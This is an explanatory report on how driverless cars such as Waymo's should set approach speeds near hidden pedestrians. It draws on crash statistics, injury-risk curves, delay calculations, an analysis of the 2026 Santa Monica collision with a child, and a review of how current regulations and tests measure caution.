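Larger datasets don't show that other drivers hit robotaxis from behind unusually often. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas. They read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Per mile, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into the back of human-driven vehicles. That estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and its 95% confidence interval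 runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven vehicles did.

Waymo's total crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, but the reduction in rear impacts was smaller. Rear impacts made up 20% of Waymo's crashes, against 11% for human drivers. This could mean that the cars had become good at avoiding their own mistakes but could do little about other people's, or that they braked more abruptly than the drivers behind them expected.

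Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined this second possibility using reports from all US operators. Automated cars were already stationary in 52% of the more serious rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, and Jang found no sign in these figures that abrupt braking was leading to rear impacts. But a car hit while braking is still moving, so the comparison can't rule out that explanation. Reports of the car's deceleration in the two seconds before impact would be much better evidence.

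### If people learn that cars always stop

The discussion so far is based on pedestrians behaving as they do now. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball predicted that they would not. He treats crossing a road as a game of chicken, in which a pedestrian usually waits because a driver may be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. Once people know that automated cars will always yield, he argues, they can step out with little fear, and the cars become slow and unattractive in busy streets.

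In its simplest form, a person steps out when

q × C < W

where q is the chance that the car fails to stop, C is the cost to them of being hit and W is the value of not having to wait. A planner with a conservative bound makes q very small. Even a small W is then enough, and the cautious planner has increased the number of people it must stop for. More of them also means more hard braking for passengers and following drivers.

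The effect could be weaker while most traffic is human-driven, because stepping out without looking remains dangerous and people may not be able to tell from the kerb which cars will yield. Even a car designed to yield can't stop for someone who appears a metre in front of it. The prediction is based on reasoning about incentives, and testing it would require counting, over several years, how often people step out in front of recognisable robotaxis and ordinary cars on the same streets. Even without that evidence, a developer should not assume that emergence rates recorded before a fleet arrives will still hold afterwards.

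### How injury risk rises with impact speed

Despite these drawbacks, conservative bounds lead to fewer and slower impacts. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated injury risk from 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck someone aged 16 or over. They weighted the cases to match national figures because their databases overrepresented severe crashes. The risk of a serious injury reached 10% at an impact speed of 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h, and the risk of death reached 50% at 68 km/h.

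The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where both work, gives further points on the curves in IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024):

| Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 km/h (20 mph) | 46% | 18% | 1% |
| 56 km/h (35 mph) | 86% | 67% | 19% |

Vehicle shape matters most at higher speeds. At 24 km/h, the risk of serious injury was 9% for a car of typical height and 11% for a typical pickup truck. At 56 km/h, it was 52% for the car and 91% for the pickup. A developer who moves a planner from a low car to a tall van therefore needs to reconsider any impact speed the planner allows.

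The curves leave out children, the group for whom planners most need high bounds on speed. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* describes tests in which a 133 kg robot struck a child dummy's head. At 5 km/h the measured forces were very low, but at 11 km/h they corresponded to a 14% risk of serious injury. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives about 3% for an adult at that speed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a robot striking at head height differs from a car bonnet, but an impact limit of 10 km/h may protect a child much less than it protects an adult.

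### Delay per kilometre against the risk removed

Take a street with a 30 km/h limit and ten places per kilometre, evenly spaced, from which someone could run out 2 m from the car's path. The car slows gently to the permitted speed before each place and then speeds up again at the same rate. Each place costs it

delay = (V − v)² / (bV)

where V is its normal speed, v the permitted speed and b the rate at which it slows and speeds up, here 1.5 m/s². Now suppose an adult runs out at 2.8 m/s. With the usual half-second response and 6.5 m/s² braking, and treating the car's speed as steady while it passes:

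| | No slowing | Bound of 2.0 m/s | Bound of 2.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed past each place | 30 km/h | 23 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Delay per kilometre | none | 2.7 s | 25 s |
| Period in which the runner can't set off without being hit | 0.43 s | 0.29 s | none |
| Worst impact | 25 km/h | 18 km/h | none |
| Risk of serious injury in that impact | 11% | 6% | none |

Driving the kilometre without slowing takes 120 s, so the lower bound adds 2% and the higher one 21%. If parked vans line the whole street, the car never gets back to 30 km/h, and the delay rises to 34 s with the lower bound and about four minutes with the higher one. The injury risks come from Monfort and Mueller's formula and are rough at these speeds, because three-quarters of the crashes in their data happened at 19 km/h or more.

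To compare delay with risk, the developer needs to know how often someone runs out. If it happens once a day at each place, at a random moment, the chance that it falls within the 0.29 s in which the car would hit them is about 1 in 300,000 per pass. Raising the bound from 2.0 to 2.8 m/s removes that chance at a cost of 2.2 s per pass. Dividing the delay by the chance gives the delay for each collision prevented:

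| How often someone runs out of each place | From no slowing to a bound of 2.0 m/s | From 2.0 to 2.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| once a day | 1.9 days | 7.7 days |
| once a month | 57 days | 230 days |
| once a year | 1.9 years | 7.7 years |

The second step adds four times as much delay per collision prevented as the first. A developer who considers a collision as bad as a year of delay, one of the values used earlier, would take the second step only where someone runs out more often than about once in seven weeks. The delay per serious injury prevented is much longer, because at most 6% of these collisions would seriously injure an adult. It is at least four months if someone runs out daily, and at least 127 years if someone runs out once a year.

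These delays are for one vehicle, so the developer should multiply them by the number of people on board and add the delay to people in any cars behind. The total is far higher for a full bus, while an empty robotaxi delays only the traffic following it. Nearly half of the Waymos in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody on board.

Developers can measure a car's braking and response time and look up running speeds and injury risks, but they usually don't know how often people emerge, which is the first column of the last table.

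A fleet could collect this data, but slowly. If a passing car can watch one place for five seconds and someone runs out of it once a month, the fleet will see it happen about once in 500,000 passes. It would have to combine data from thousands of similar places, such as all parked vans near schools, and the average could still hide the few where children run out every afternoon. A fixed camera at a single place would record about twelve cases a year if someone ran out monthly, and several hundred if it happened daily.

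## Judging whether the vehicle slowed enough

Without good data on how often people run into the road, regulators and the public tend to judge a car's speed by individual collisions. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo and the US regulator have since asked different questions about the car's speed.

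NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. In the oncoming lane, five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the Waymo, went round the front of that vehicle and crossed "at a rapid pace" behind the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width.

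The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the Suburban as double-parked, but the NTSB's account draws on video from the school and the car. A planner that places phantom pedestrians only in areas marked as walkable on its map would not have placed any between vehicles queuing in a traffic lane. A human driver, though, would see a queue outside a school at 8:30 in the morning as a strong sign that children are about to get out of the vehicles.

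The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments before, but it may not have been. If the girl came into view when the car was about 7 m from her route, the car could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph by then with an acceleration of only about 1.3 m/s². The car's speed log would show whether it exceeded 15 mph in the zone.

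### Reacting well and approaching carefully

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo adds that, in its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been going 17 mph at all. Waymo's comparison takes that speed as given and measures the braking, so even if the car brakes better than any human, the comparison doesn't show that it approached slowly enough.

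Waymo didn't name the model, but it was almost certainly NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), a TechCrunch article, attributes the 14 mph figure to the model Waymo had used for several years. Waymo (2022) described its papers on human response times and comparisons as peer-reviewed.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain how NIEON works. Analysts mark when another road user's behaviour first becomes surprising and when the evidence of danger is complete. A statistical model fitted to real crashes and near-crashes converts the time between these two points into a response time. The simulated driver then brakes, with deceleration increasing at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². The simulation also tries swerving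 to each side while braking.

Until the emergency begins, the NIEON model uses the Waymo car's movements, including its speed. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish avoiding a conflict, which includes "managing occlusions" and keeping to the speed limit, from avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun. They use NIEON only for collision avoidance. The 14 mph figure is therefore for a modeled human driver whose speed past the queue was set to the Waymo's 17 mph.

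Comparing the software with the NIEON model is a sensible way to test reactions, and a demanding one, since no real driver is always attentive. In 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the Waymo software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. But the model can't show that a careful human would have done worse in Santa Monica, because a careful human might have approached more slowly.

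Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so avoided the panic stop. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, asked Waymo to release video showing what the girl was doing before she emerged. The video could show whether the sensors could have detected a clue, such as an opening door, before she came into view.

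Waymo also uses NIEON to decide whether its software is ready for the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a library of situations in which another road user does something surprising and the car needs an urgent manoeuvre. The software must match or beat NIEON across groups of similar situations. NIEON gets whichever result is best from braking, swerving left or swerving right, an advantage no real driver has. If the tests set NIEON's approach speed in the same way, a car that passes every queue too fast could still do well. Kusano and colleagues say this is one of many methods Waymo uses, so it may check approach speeds elsewhere.

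In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD, or Reference Driver. Waymo says ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict, an ability the Santa Monica comparison lacked. The research behind it, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), tested the model on only three conflicts between cars: a vehicle braking ahead, an oncoming vehicle crossing into the lane, and a vehicle failing to give way at a junction. None involved a pedestrian or a blocked view.

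The model driver also assumes that others will follow traffic norms until they visibly break them, much as Koschi's planner does. Whether it would slow for a queue outside a school would depend on which norms its developers include. Waymo's announcement did not include a ReD result for the Santa Monica collision.

### Working backwards from the impact

A rough calculation, independent of Waymo and the investigators, shows how much slower the car would have needed to go. The road was dry, so take a deceleration of 7.5 m/s². Let v be the approach speed (17 mph, or 7.60 m/s) and w the impact speed (6 mph, or 2.68 m/s). The distance covered while braking was

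(v² − w²)/(2a) = (7.60² − 2.68²)/(2 × 7.5) = 3.4 m

With a half-second response, the car travelled another 3.8 m before the brakes took effect, so it was about 7.2 m from the girl's route when she came into view. The highest speed from which it could have stopped in that distance is 7.28 m/s, or 16.3 mph.

This result hardly depends on the assumed response time. It is 15.9 mph with no delay and 16.5 mph with a one-second delay. It would be slightly higher if the impact speed was well below 6 mph. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied until moments earlier, the car would have stopped 0.8 m short of her.

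Such a small amount of extra slowing is enough because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last part of the stop. A car braking at 7.5 m/s² is still doing 6 mph half a metre before it stops. She was also nearly across, so a slower car might have missed her without stopping, a possibility the calculation does not include.

By the same figures, if the car and Waymo's simulated human braked equally hard, the car hit the girl at 6 mph rather than 14 only because it started braking about a quarter of a second earlier. That is a real advantage, since her injuries could have been much worse at 14 mph. But in this case driving 4 mph slower would have helped more, because a human who came past at 13 mph and reacted a quarter of a second later than the Waymo would not have hit her at all.

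### What a bound for a running child would have required

Slowing to 16 mph would have been enough for this child, who appeared when the car was about 7 m away. A worst-case bound has to cover a child who appears at any distance, so it requires a much lower speed.

The required speed depends on the clearance between the car's path and the queue. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give this distance, but two vehicles about 2 m wide, each in the middle of its lane, would pass 1 m apart in 3 m lanes and 1.5 m apart in 3.5 m lanes. The girl's movement is consistent with this range. If she ran at 2.8 m/s and was in view for 1.2 s, she covered a little over 3 m, of which nearly 2 m was in front of the car.

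The table applies Graubohm and colleagues' geometry for hidden people to a child 25 cm wide. It assumes a half-second response, a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a sensor on the front corner farther from the queue. The last column reverses the calculation to give the speed bound implied by a pass at 17 mph.

| Clearance | Highest speed with a bound of 2.8 m/s | Fastest hidden child for whom 17 mph is safe |
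|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4 mph | 1.1 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 7 mph | 1.6 m/s |
| 2 m | 10 mph | 2.1 m/s |
| 3 m | 21 mph | 3.2 m/s |

At the likely clearances, a planner that allowed for a running child would have passed the queue at 4 to 7 mph. The vehicle passed at 17 mph, which is slow enough to protect only someone who walks out, whatever assumptions its planner used.

A lower speed also delays the vehicle. If the queue was about 35 m long, passing it takes under five seconds at 17 mph, about 11 seconds at 7 mph and about 20 seconds at 4 mph.

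### Why one collision can't settle the right speed

Slowing to 16 mph instead of 17 would have been enough only because of when the girl set off, so it doesn't follow that the car was going 1 mph too fast. At a clearance of 1.5 m, that reduction lowers the worst possible impact speed with a child running at 2.8 m/s only from about 15 to 14 mph.

Small changes in the circumstances would have produced very different results from the same approach speed:

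| What changes | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| nothing | 6 mph |
| she appears 0.1 s earlier | no contact |
| she appears 0.1 s later | 10 mph |
| she appears 0.25 s later | 13 mph |
| the road is wet (4 m/s²) | 12 mph |

If she had appeared a tenth of a second earlier, the car would have stopped just short of her and there would probably have been no federal inquiry. The car's decision to pass at 17 mph would have been the same. Judging that decision by its outcome would make it good in that case and bad if she had appeared a quarter of a second later.

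The collision shows that a child can run out of a queue near this school, which makes it hard to call the event unforeseeable. But a single collision is weak evidence of how often this happens. With one event in a known number of passes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times that rate. Under the earlier comparison of delay and risk, that range could easily include both rates at which 7 mph is worth the delay and rates at which it isn't.

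An assessor therefore has to judge the rule that set the speed, and whether its assumptions were reasonable when the car applied it. If Waymo assumed that nobody would run out from between the queuing vehicles, it needs to justify that assumption whether or not the car hit anyone.

### Where the inquiries stand

Neither federal inquiry had published a conclusion by early autumn 2026. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26001) five days after the crash. It covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and includes their intended behaviour in and around school zones, their compliance with speed limits and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is separately determining the probable cause and plans to issue safety recommendations. TechCrunch reported in June that both inquiries were still open, and the NTSB's page listed no probable cause in September.

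Waymo has replied to an information request from NHTSA, but the public copy leaves the answers blank. NHTSA asked how often each vehicle had driven through a school zone, how Waymo maps these zones and sets the speed in them, and how its cars recognise children and groups of children. It also requested video from the 30 seconds before each incident, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions of where other road users would go.

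Investigators could use the count of school-zone trips to estimate a rate per pass. The predictions could show whether the software had allowed for anyone in the gaps between the vehicles. But in requests 2 to 12, NHTSA does not directly ask for the maximum speed the planner assumes for a hidden person, and without that number it would have to infer the bound from the car's behaviour.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus safety violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The inquiry is separate from the Santa Monica case and concerns rules for stopped buses, so it provides no direct evidence about how fast the cars pass hidden areas.

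### What current rules and tests measure

Most rules and tests for this situation concern what happens once the person appears. For example, the European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, requires a vehicle to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a hidden pedestrian. The regulation doesn't apply in California, but the Waymo in Santa Monica wouldn't have met this requirement. It slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a reduction of about 18 km/h, and would have had to slow to 4.6 mph or less before hitting the girl.

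The rule measures how much speed a vehicle loses, so it can make a faster approach look better. A car that passed the queue at 15 km/h could not lose 20 km/h even by stopping, but it would presumably satisfy any sensible reading of the rule if it avoided the child.

At 17 mph, the same regulation excuses a collision with anyone who enters the lane less than about 0.9 s before impact. A child running from between the queuing vehicles would probably have got 30 cm into the lane only about half a second before the car reached her path, so the regulation would have excused a collision with her.

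The European Commission's 2026 rules for automated valet parking come closer to answering NHTSA's question, because they allow no collisions in the direction of driving. A car that can't stop for someone stepping out from between parked vehicles therefore has to drive more slowly beforehand. These rules cover car parks, where a few seconds of delay matter less than on a street.

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping is for highways, where a planner seldom has to consider a child behind a parked van. Scanlon and colleagues note that the regulation sets performance requirements using a model driver with a fixed response time. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, explains that such a driver should be careful and competent, and links carefulness to perceiving a risk in time.

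Kusano and colleagues cite a draft ISO standard on scenario-based testing of automated vehicles. It gives a similar target as an example, that the vehicle should prevent any accident a competent and careful human driver could prevent. This target could cover slowing beforehand, but only if the model driver chooses its own approach speed. If the model driver starts at the vehicle's speed, as NIEON does, the test leaves out much of what makes a driver careful.

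Euro NCAP's child test, in which the dummy moves at 5 km/h, also measures only the car's reaction. Suppose the dummy comes into view 1 m from the car's path and heads for the middle of a car 2 m wide. It gets there in 1.4 s, and a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7.5 m/s² can stop in time from 50 km/h. For a child running at 2.8 m/s, the time halves, and the highest speed from which the car can stop in time falls to 12 km/h.

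| Rule or test | What it asks for | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, hidden pedestrian | at least 20 km/h of slowing before impact | braking after the person appears |
| EU rules for valet parking | no collision in the direction of driving | speed beforehand and braking |
| UN lane-keeping regulation | performance set by a model driver | reaction to a conflict |
| Euro NCAP child test | response to a dummy at 5 km/h | braking after the dummy appears |
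| Waymo's NIEON comparison | at least as good a response as the model's | reaction from the car's own speed |
| NHTSA inquiry | "appropriate caution" | speed beforehand, with no set limit |

A developer could pass all the braking tests in this table with a car that never slows for a parked van. A running dummy would make the Euro NCAP test harder, but a developer might still pass it with faster braking alone at some clearances. A direct test of caution would send the car past the same obstruction many times, with nobody behind the obstruction, and record the car's speed. The tester would have to vary the place and the obstruction, or developers could train the car to recognise the test.

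### What an assessor should ask for

For Santa Monica, the public record gives the approach speed and a dry road, but not the clearance, the response time or the assumptions behind the speed. An assessor who wants to judge the approach as well as the braking should ask the developer for:

- The stated speed bound for each type of road user, with any acceleration limit, and whether the bound for hidden people differs from the one for people in view. If a learned planner has no explicit bound, the assessor can calculate the one its speeds imply. A pass at 17 mph with a clearance of 1.5 m implies 1.6 m/s, for example.
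- The evidence for that bound. Recordings of adults crossing a campus say little about nine-year-olds late for school. The developer should also explain any rule that lets the planner assume nobody will emerge, and where that rule applies.
- Recorded violations, with the number of encounters or passes in which they could have occurred. The count should include people who exceeded the bound without being hit.
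- The response time that the car achieves on the road, from the first sensor data on a person to effective braking. The slow cases matter more than the average. In Santa Monica, responding a tenth of a second later would have raised the impact speed from 6 to 10 mph.
- The road friction that the planner assumes, how it estimates friction while driving, and how much it slows in the wet. If it passes school queues at 17 mph in all weathers, its margin on a wet road is much smaller.
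- The car's speed past hidden areas on ordinary trips, together with the clearance each time. Almost all of these passes end without anyone appearing, so they show the car's usual caution without the influence of a lucky or unlucky outcome. If the developer states a bound of 2.8 m/s but the logs show the car regularly passing queues at 17 mph with a metre to spare, the planner is not applying that bound.
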